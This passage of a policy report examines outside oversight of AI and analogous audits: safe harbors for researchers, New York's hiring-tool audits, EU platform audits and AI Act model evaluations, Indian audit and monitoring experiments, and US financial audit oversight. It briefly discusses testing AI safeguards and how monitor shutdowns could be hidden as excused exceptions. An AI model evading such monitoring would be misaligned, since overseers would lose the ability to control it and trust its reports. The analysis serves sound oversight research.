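Some independent researchers not only read documents but also test deployed systems through ordinary accounts, which they can do without the developer's invitation. But to find out whether a safeguard works, a researcher has to try to break it, and companies' terms of use commonly forbid that. The company can close the account, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit.

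Account closures alone can end a study. Suppose a company's automatic checks close an account after one in 200 forbidden requests on average, and a researcher needs to make 500. The chance of finishing with the account still open is (1 − 1/200)^500, or about 8 percent.

Researchers have proposed "safe harbors," rules that protect people who test systems in good faith and follow stated conditions. A workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for safe harbors for outside evaluators. Longpre argues in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that companies' own teams, however good, cannot find every flaw in systems that so many people use in so many ways. He wants legal protection for outside testers, a shared system for reporting flaws, and payments for those who find them. Software companies already do much of this for security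 flaws.

A company can withdraw a safe harbor that it has only promised, so a law would give researchers more security. Somebody also has to decide who is acting in good faith, and a company that makes that decision could exclude its critics. Companies are reasonably concerned that a criminal probing a model for weaknesses looks much like a researcher doing the same. Registering tests in advance, or reporting flaws privately before publishing them, would help tell the two apart.

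A safe harbor would help outsiders test only deployed systems, because the public cannot access the models that developers use internally. It also would not have helped Johnston, who was subpoenaed in a lawsuit between other parties, not over any test of OpenAI's models.

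## Audits required by law in New York City and the European Union

Volunteers who test AI systems without permission can lose their accounts, and assessors who work inside a company can lose their access. Lawmakers can reduce this dependence on the company's cooperation by requiring organizations to hire an auditor every year and publish the findings. New York City has done this since July 2023 for software that screens job applicants, and the European Union does it for the largest online platforms. Under both laws, the audited organization chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that researchers have tested in field experiments in India. For general-purpose AI models, the EU instead gave the European Commission the power to conduct evaluations itself.

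### How New York measures bias

Local Law 144 forbids employers in New York City from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor apart from the audit fee.

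The audit centers on a number called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, gives an example in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool screens 2,571 resumes and advances 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent). The impact ratio for women is 0.47 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.98. The tool also advances 52 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. American employers watch for ratios below 0.8, which are a warning sign under the "four-fifths rule," a long-standing rule of thumb in discrimination law.

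Auditors must also calculate the ratio for combinations of sex and race. In the city's example, the tool advances 215 of 412 white men and 7 of 17 Native American women, so the ratio for those women is 0.79, the only one in the example below 0.8. Because the group is so small, advancing one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city therefore lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, provided they explain the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate. The 17 women are 0.7 percent of the applicants, so an auditor could lawfully omit their ratio.

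When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. This comparison can miss bias at the cutoff an employer uses. If an employer interviews only the top 5 percent, two groups can be equally likely to score above the median and still have very different chances of an interview.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can exclude certain periods of past data as long as the summary discloses the choice. The law does not forbid a tool with a bad ratio. It relies on publicity, which is meant to lead applicants to avoid biased employers and employers to buy fairer tools.

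### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether employers were publishing audit reports and candidate notices a few months after the law took effect. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and look for these documents on employers' websites and job listings. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers checked their findings. The sample of 391 employers came mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it leans toward professional jobs.

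The students found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The count of notices may be a little low, because the students did not submit applications and would have missed notices mailed to applicants.

The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the city let employers decide whether the law covered them. The law covers an employer only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers use the same resume scorer to choose whom to interview. One gives the score 60 percent of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 40 percent, and the other reverses the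 two. Only the first needs an audit, although applicants would notice no difference.

*Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Outsiders cannot tell why an employer has no audit on its website. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may prefer not to publish its audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. According to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), Ben Fichter, whose firm had audited tools for a few dozen vendors, heard the same argument. Many employers told themselves that their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making" and so fell outside the definition. The city's first proposal would have covered most such tools.

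Employers also had a reason to hide an audit, because a rejected applicant could use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fine. Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and did not post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search.

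The number of published audits has grown since. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

### Enforcement by complaint

DCWP mostly waited for job seekers to complain. That was unlikely to uncover much, since applicants seldom know that software rejected them. Employers are supposed to notify them about the tool, but an employer that has decided the law does not apply to it sends no notice. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints at the time of its publication, and in June 2025 the department's commissioner still reported no significant number (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources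 to fill that gap.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that found the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the calls were misrouted and never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

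DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its workbook for such investigations or consulted the city's technology office, though both were available. It had also chosen the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, so its review could not detect missing audits.

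These figures give a rough idea of how little an employer had to fear. Suppose an applicant phones in a complaint about an employer that has broken the law for a full year. The call has a 25 percent chance of reaching the department. If reviewers then notice one violation in 17, the chance of being caught is

0.25 × 1/17 ≈ 1.5 percent

The largest fine for a single violation lasting a year is $547,500 (365 days at $1,500), so the expected penalty is about $8,000. The expected penalty could be much higher, because the two rates come from different tests and the 17 violations were only potential ones. But when enforcement relies on complaints, an employer that nobody complains about has no risk of being fined, whatever the maximum.

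DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations on its own, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. *Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller thought the department had that power and rarely used it.

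### New York since the review

DCWP has since gained a more aggressive leader and more money. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. In September the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). Mayuga had said the department lacked these skills. In October it proposed a rule that would bar companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer protection laws by blaming their technology.

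The division's work will extend beyond hiring tools. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces, but the firm's examples of penalties and lawsuits concern workers' pay, including a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine has also emphasized enforcing existing laws on AI, which would favor action under Local Law 144. The scope test has not changed, so an investigator must still establish how much weight an employer gave its tool.

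Changes in discrimination law have altered the risk of publishing a bad ratio. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritizing claims of "disparate impact," meaning discrimination shown by results instead of intent. In June 2026, the Justice Department declared the federal guidelines on such claims unconstitutional, according to National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Hiring Is Here; So Are the Litigation Risks*. New York State, by contrast, wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer in the city now has less reason to fear federal enforcement, but an applicant can still use the employer's audit against it under state law.

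### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services, including the algorithms that recommend posts and target advertising. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor checks every obligation in the act, including how a platform handles complaints and how it assesses "systemic risks" to public health, elections and other matters. The auditor grades compliance "positive," "positive with comments" or "negative," and recommends improvements. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't, and it must publish both the audit report and its response.

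The European Commission designates by name each platform that must be audited, so platforms cannot decide for themselves that the law does not apply. As a result, coverage is far broader than in New York. Of the 25 services that owed an audit in 2025, 23 had published one by December, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The exceptions were the online marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX.

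Article 37 also has stricter independence rules than Local Law 144. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. However, a platform can replace its auditor at any time.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three of the world's largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. The cost of the audits is hard to establish because Article 37 does not require platforms to disclose the fee they pay. The Commission can also charge platforms a yearly fee for its own supervision, capped at 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income, so the EU budget need not cover the full cost.

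### Results of the first two rounds

KPMG compared the reports from the first two rounds. It had audited some of the platforms itself, but its figures come from published documents.

| | First round (2023–24) | Second round (2024–25) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
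| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look harsh because one failed obligation is normally enough to make the whole opinion negative, so they are a poor measure of how bad a platform's record is. The results for individual obligations are more useful. In the second round, platforms most often failed the duty to tell people promptly what they had decided about a complaint of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. On that duty, 43 percent of the reports were negative.

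KPMG describes the fall in negative grades from 11 to 6 percent as steady improvement. Some of it probably is, since platforms had a year to correct faults the first audits identified. But the percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If a platform fails ten of its 100 obligations and the auditor grades all 100, 10 percent of the grades are negative. If the auditor declines to judge five of the failures, 5 of 95 grades are negative, or about 5 percent, although the platform has changed nothing. Four platforms also joined in the second round, so the two groups are not quite the same.

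Auditors treated similar cases differently. Because of ongoing Commission investigations, the auditor of X (formerly Twitter) gave a negative overall opinion, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Some reports described how the auditor had tested each obligation, while others gave only partial descriptions. Wikipedia went from being the only service without a negative grade to having the highest share of negative grades. This may be partly because KPMG applied its grade for each article of the law to every obligation in that article.

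The scope of the audits is still growing. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's magazine *Compact*, predicted that the third round, for 2025–26, would also cover a code of conduct on disinformation, new guidelines on protecting children and new rules on giving researchers data. Unless audit fees grow too, auditors will have less time for each item.

### X changes its auditor

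The audits are weakest on systemic risk, the part of the law closest to the concerns about AI models. The law does not specify how well a platform must assess its risks, and the auditors had no benchmark to apply. Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, read all 19 first-round reports and found that most auditors had checked paperwork, such as whether a platform had a documented process and whether each listed risk had a matching remedy. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but none of the three said that a platform had skipped a required assessment for a particular feature.

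Auditors were even less willing to give a conclusion where the Commission had opened an investigation. A European industry group that includes the big accounting firms had advised that auditors should often withhold a conclusion in such cases. For this reason, auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, was an exception. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI still reached conclusions on systemic risk, and they were the only negative ones in that round of audits. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data risks but never produced it. FTI also criticized X's assessment of its policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting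 their reach. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk and had not considered that it might also create risk.

X refused to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the Commission might reach a different view. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO reached no conclusion on matters under investigation and gave X no rating worse than "positive with comments" on any individual obligation. Of the original 19 platforms, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

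Changing auditors is legal, and some European audit rules require it from time to time so that auditors do not grow too close to their clients. X may also have had reasons it did not make public. But the change replaced the most critical report of the first round with one that left out its main subject, and Albert asks whether this amounts to capture. FTI lost a client after a critical report, while 17 of the other 18 platforms kept their auditors. Auditors could learn from this that criticism may lose them clients, even if no one bribes or threatens them.

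### The case for the platform audits

The European Commission bases its decisions and fines under the Digital Services Act on its own findings, and the audits are meant to give it an extra, independent view of every large platform each year. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission adopted detailed rules that require platforms to verify an auditor's skills and independence and call for a clear audit opinion. Accounting firms can also cover 25 services a year far sooner than the Commission could hire inspectors to do it.

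Auditors say they give no opinion on matters under open investigation because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The first reason has some force, but it would equally justify giving an opinion with a warning to readers. An investigation can take years, and appeals longer, so a platform could go without an outside opinion for as long as it is under suspicion. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the law lets auditors withhold these opinions, and the Commission had not ruled on this by December 2025.

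The audits matter because the Commission's own enforcement has been slow. By January 2026 it had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding promises and one with a €120 million fine on X for breaking the transparency rules. Albert attributes the slow pace partly to the law's complexity and partly to expected retaliation from American companies and the Trump administration. An audit with firm conclusions would give the Commission findings to act on and make inaction more awkward.

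### Public evaluation of general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to hire an auditor every year. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must do its own evaluations, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

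That chapter commits developers to having independent outside evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own staff. There are two exceptions. The first covers models about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, which should seldom help a developer whose new model is the most capable yet. The second applies when a developer has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception could become common, and offering only a few days of access makes it less likely that a suitable evaluator will accept.

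Signatories also promise that after a model's release they will give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and will not retaliate legally against evaluators who follow basic rules. These promises provide much of the safe harbor that independent researchers have asked for, but only at the companies that signed.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models. It can demand documents. If they are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel of outside experts can prompt an evaluation by alerting the Commission. The developer must give access to the model through its programming interface, or even to the source code. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual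 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the evaluators discussed so far could compel a developer to admit them. Experts appointed by the Commission also do not need the developer's goodwill to be appointed again.

But the Commission doesn't have to evaluate any model in a given year, and it may hesitate to. Evaluating a model against the wishes of its American developer would risk the same political retaliation that has slowed the cases against platforms.

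The AI Office's staff and budget also limit how far it can use this power. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but only some of them work on the safety of general-purpose models, because the office also handles research funding, policy and support for industry. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no comparable legal power over developers, has over 100 technical staff. The AI Office therefore buys in expertise. METR advises it, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with AI safety, covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

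At about $1.15 to the euro, that sum is $10.4 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, it would pay for 17 to 35 company audits at the shallowest level, or about ten at the next level. The contracts also have to pay for developing tests, so without a larger budget the AI Office could not examine every model above the European threshold even once. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by June 2025.

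## Auditor and monitoring experiments in India

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, like employers in New York and online platforms in Europe, used to choose and pay their auditors. In 2009, economists and the state's pollution regulator changed that arrangement for about half of 473 factories and measured how much more honest the auditors became. The same economists also tested the effect of doubling a regulator's inspections. Two other experiments, in neighboring Rajasthan, followed the monitoring of teachers and nurses long enough to see whether it kept working.

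### Gujarat's audit market

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts. The court ordered yearly audits of plants with a high potential to pollute, to supplement inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulated about 20,000 plants. An auditor spent about a day at each plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

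The formal rules were strict. An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with ten under Europe's Digital Services Act, and the board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The board trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

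### Four changes for 233 plants

The trial covered the small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that needed an audit from a private firm. Most of them made textiles. For 2009 and 2010, 240 plants stayed under the old system and a random selection of 233 moved to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
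2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

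Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with a second team's findings under both systems.

### False reports and real pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that most plants were just within the legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, which was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. They put 93 percent of plants within the limit, and 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Back-checks found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

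The table combines five water pollutants and three air pollutants.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors still put 39 percent of dust readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in back-checks. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

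Plants responded by reducing pollution, mainly of water. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. J-PAL, the research center to which the study's economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the high readings were genuine.

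Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The board's penalties explain why. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the board threatened closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. An honest audit therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to cut pollution than it gave other plants.

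### Why misreporting stopped paying

An auditor who files a false report keeps the client but risks being caught. Misreporting pays when

V > q × L

where V is the value of keeping the client, q is the chance of being caught and L is the loss if caught. This is the auditor's counterpart to the condition under which audits deter companies from cheating.

Suppose keeping a plant as a client is worth 20,000 rupees to an auditor, and the auditor would lose 200,000 rupees in future work if it lost its certificate. If the chance of being caught misreporting is 2 percent, the expected loss is 4,000 rupees, so misreporting to keep the client is profitable. If back-checks raise the chance to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to 40,000 rupees and misreporting is no longer profitable.

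But an auditor who invents readings also saves the cost of taking them, which Duflo and colleagues put at about 26,000 rupees per audit for travel, sampling and laboratory work. Adding this saving, S, to the left side gives V + S > q × L, which changes the answer.

| Arrangement | Gain from misreporting (V + S), rupees | Chance of being caught | Expected loss, rupees | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
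| Plant chooses and pays, no back-checks | 46,000 | 2% | 4,000 | Misreporting |
| Plant chooses and pays, with back-checks | 46,000 | 20% | 40,000 | Misreporting |
| Random assignment and central payment, no back-checks | 26,000 | 2% | 4,000 | Misreporting |
| Random assignment and central payment, with back-checks | 26,000 | 20% | 40,000 | Honesty |

In this example, the reforms work only together. Back-checks alone fail because the auditor still wants to please the client, and under random assignment alone an unchecked auditor can collect the fee without visiting the plant. The values of V and L are invented, and with a larger L back-checks alone would be enough. Even with both reforms, a plant could restore the old result with a bribe of more than 14,000 rupees.

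When pay depends on accuracy, inaccurate auditors also lose income, even if the board never withdraws a certificate. An auditor with ten assigned plants who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter would earn 175,000 rupees less that year.

The trial cannot show which of these changes mattered most, because the 233 plants received them all together. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and the new fee was also nearly twice the usual price. There is weaker evidence on accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, while it stayed flat under the old system. Auditors at old-system plants also reported more accurately if they had recently had a back-check. The higher fee probably did little by itself, since auditors could have kept the extra money if nobody checked their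 work.

The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Twice as many inspections

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also ran an experiment on the board's own inspections alongside the audit trial, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The board doubled its rate of inspection for one group of plants but had to choose at random where the extra visits went. Compliance rose only slightly.

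The researchers blame poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits. Many of the extra random visits therefore went to plants the board had seen little reason to visit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

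Suppose that 100 inspections chosen by the board cut pollution by 300 tons, and that another 100 at random would cut it by about 100 more. Doubling the inspections would then increase abatement by a third. Breadth of coverage would improve far more, since inspectors would now visit many plants they had rarely visited before. An annual report that counted visits would show a doubling.

Assigning auditors at random helped in the audit trial because plants could no longer pick a lenient one. Random assignment did little in the inspection trial, where it kept the board from using what it knew about which plants were dirty to decide where to inspect.

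However, the 2018 study also found that the board had poor information on pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator that visits only the plants it suspects will learn little about the others, so some random visits are worth keeping even if each one finds less. Honest audits could also help a regulator choose where to send its inspectors, but Gujarat's old audit reports were too unreliable for this.

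AI audits often use neither kind of selection. METR has done its deepest reviews at developers that gave it access, and New York City reviewed only employers that had already published an audit. More checks of the same kind would not reach the organizations most likely to have something to hide.

### Teachers with cameras

Seva Mandir, a nonprofit in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, runs small village schools with one teacher each, so a school closes whenever its teacher is absent. In August 2003, its teachers were absent 44 percent of the time. The next month, Seva Mandir gave the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools a camera with a tamper-proof clock. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

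Pay depended on the attendance recorded in the pictures. A teacher earned 500 rupees for up to ten days' attendance in a month and 50 rupees for each further day, so 20 days paid 1,000 rupees and 26 days paid 1,300. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned 1,000 rupees a month regardless of attendance. The researchers measured attendance separately by making one unannounced visit to each school per month.

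*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan 2011) reports that teachers with cameras were absent 21 percent of the time over 30 months, compared with 42 percent for teachers without them. A year into the program, children in the camera schools also scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. There was little cheating: in 1,337 cases the researchers had both photographs and a surprise visit for the same day, and in 4 percent of those cases a teacher had left partway through a day that the photographs recorded as complete.

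Four years after the start, attendance was 72 percent in the camera schools and 61 percent in the others, so the gap had shrunk from 21 points to 11. The scheme was still running in 2009, and Seva Mandir had by then extended it to all its schools.

### Nurses with time clocks

Encouraged by the teachers' results, Seva Mandir offered to monitor government nurses in the same district, where a survey in 2002 and 2003 had found the village health posts closed 56 percent of the time. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) studies the program. On monitored days, nurses had to stamp a register three times with a machine that printed the date and time. From February 2006, nurses absent for more than half of the monitored days in a month were to lose pay for each absence, and those who did it again were to face suspension.

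Seva Mandir recorded attendance, but the government's local health centers decided on penalties, paid the salaries, and chose which absences to excuse as "exempt days," such as days spent in meetings or giving vaccinations in villages.

The largest part of the experiment compared 33 single-nurse posts, which Seva Mandir monitored on Mondays, with 39 that it did not monitor.

| Nurse present on Mondays | Monitored posts | Other posts |
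|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007 (approximate) | 25% | 35% |

In about a year and a half, the scheme went from doubling attendance to having no effect. The decline was barely visible in the official records, because exempt days and "machine problems" rose instead of recorded absences as the nurses stopped coming. The nurses reported more fieldwork, which nobody could check, although the number of official meetings had not increased. When the researchers asked the health centers for their own lists of exempt days, the centers refused. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall, and a nurse with a broken machine went unmonitored until she met Seva Mandir's staff to replace it.

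The penalties remained in the rules, but few nurses received one in the later months. The scheme had lapsed while Seva Mandir was still collecting the registers and paying for the machines.

Banerjee and colleagues trace the collapse to pressure on local health officials. The head of the district had backed the scheme, so these officials could hardly refuse it, but the nurses complained to them rather than to the head of the district. The officials found it easier to grant exemptions than to abolish the rule. Patients did not press them to enforce it. Most had already turned to private healers and doctors, and the number of patients at the posts did not increase even in the months when nurses came to work.

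The two schemes used similar technology and involved the same nonprofit, Seva Mandir, but in the teacher scheme it was both the monitor and the employer. It paid teachers by a fixed formula based on its own photographs, and no other office could excuse an absence. The teachers also had less power to resist, because they worked on short contracts and many other people wanted their jobs. Because these differences occurred together, it is unclear which mattered most. But the comparison shows that accurate records are not enough when the people who must act on them would prefer not to.

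An AI developer's own safety staff could be in the same position as the health centers. If outside assessors reported every time a monitor was switched off, and the company decided which of those were legitimate exceptions, violations could fall while exceptions rose. An assessor who tracked only violations would miss the change.

### What became of the Gujarat reforms

The pollution board's leaders approved the new audit system in 2012, but a court order had created the audits, so changing them required the court's consent. The new system took effect in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and plants pay a fixed price.

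The board dropped the back-checks when it turned the trial into policy. As of 2019, according to 3ie, which had helped to fund the trial, the board's officials still read the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had adopted only the suggestions it found practicable and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the reason was a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. In the example above, the 2015 system corresponds to the third row, where misreporting is still profitable. Officials reading a report can notice figures that contradict one another, but they cannot tell whether a plausible number just under the limit was actually measured, and false reports usually gave such numbers before the trial. The trial never tested random assignment without back-checks, so its 80 percent reduction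 in false reports is weak evidence of how honest Gujarat's auditors are today.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, held wide consultations on versions of the scheme but changed nothing. In 2019 they still let plants certify their own compliance once a year. Neither state had a body of outside auditors or a court order to build on.

In August 2025 India's national government issued rules that set up a profession of registered environmental auditors. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors, and lists auditors' independence and funding among the challenges the system still faces. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine trust in the auditors.

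Gujarat has moved toward measuring pollution without auditors. In Surat, sensors in factory chimneys send the board continuous readings of particulate pollution, and a trial there let plants trade permits to pollute. According to J-PAL, plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than those under the ordinary rules.

### Applying the four changes to AI

A common fund to pay AI evaluators, which Anthropic and others favor, would resemble Gujarat's central payment. But plants in Gujarat also stopped choosing their auditors. If each developer could still pick its evaluator from a list, the evaluator would still want to be picked again, and V would be almost as large as before, even with the fund paying.

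Random assignment needs auditors who can do each other's work. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms measuring the same list of pollutants, and more of them volunteered for the trial than it could use. AI has far fewer evaluators, and one that specializes in biological weapons cannot easily take over from one that studies deception. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year, citing financial auditors who have to learn a client's books. A developer that could not dismiss its assessor for three years would have much less influence over the reports.

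Back-checks would suit tests of models better than judgments about companies. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests, provided the developer kept the same version of the model available. If cost rose in proportion, that would add $60,000 to $120,000 to a level 1 audit at Brundage and colleagues' prices. Judgments such as whether a company assessed its risks properly are harder to back-check, because honest auditors may disagree and have no measurements to compare.

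Gujarat also had legal powers that most AI auditors lack. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30 percent of the plants in the trial filed none in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that. An AI developer with no legal duty to accept an audit could turn away an assigned auditor.

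## Oversight of financial auditors in the United States

American companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, as Gujarat's factories did before 2015, rather than having auditors assigned at random. Accounting firms policed each other until 2002, when a public board took over. The board rechecks a sample of audits and publishes what it finds. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it.

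### Peer review and Arthur Andersen

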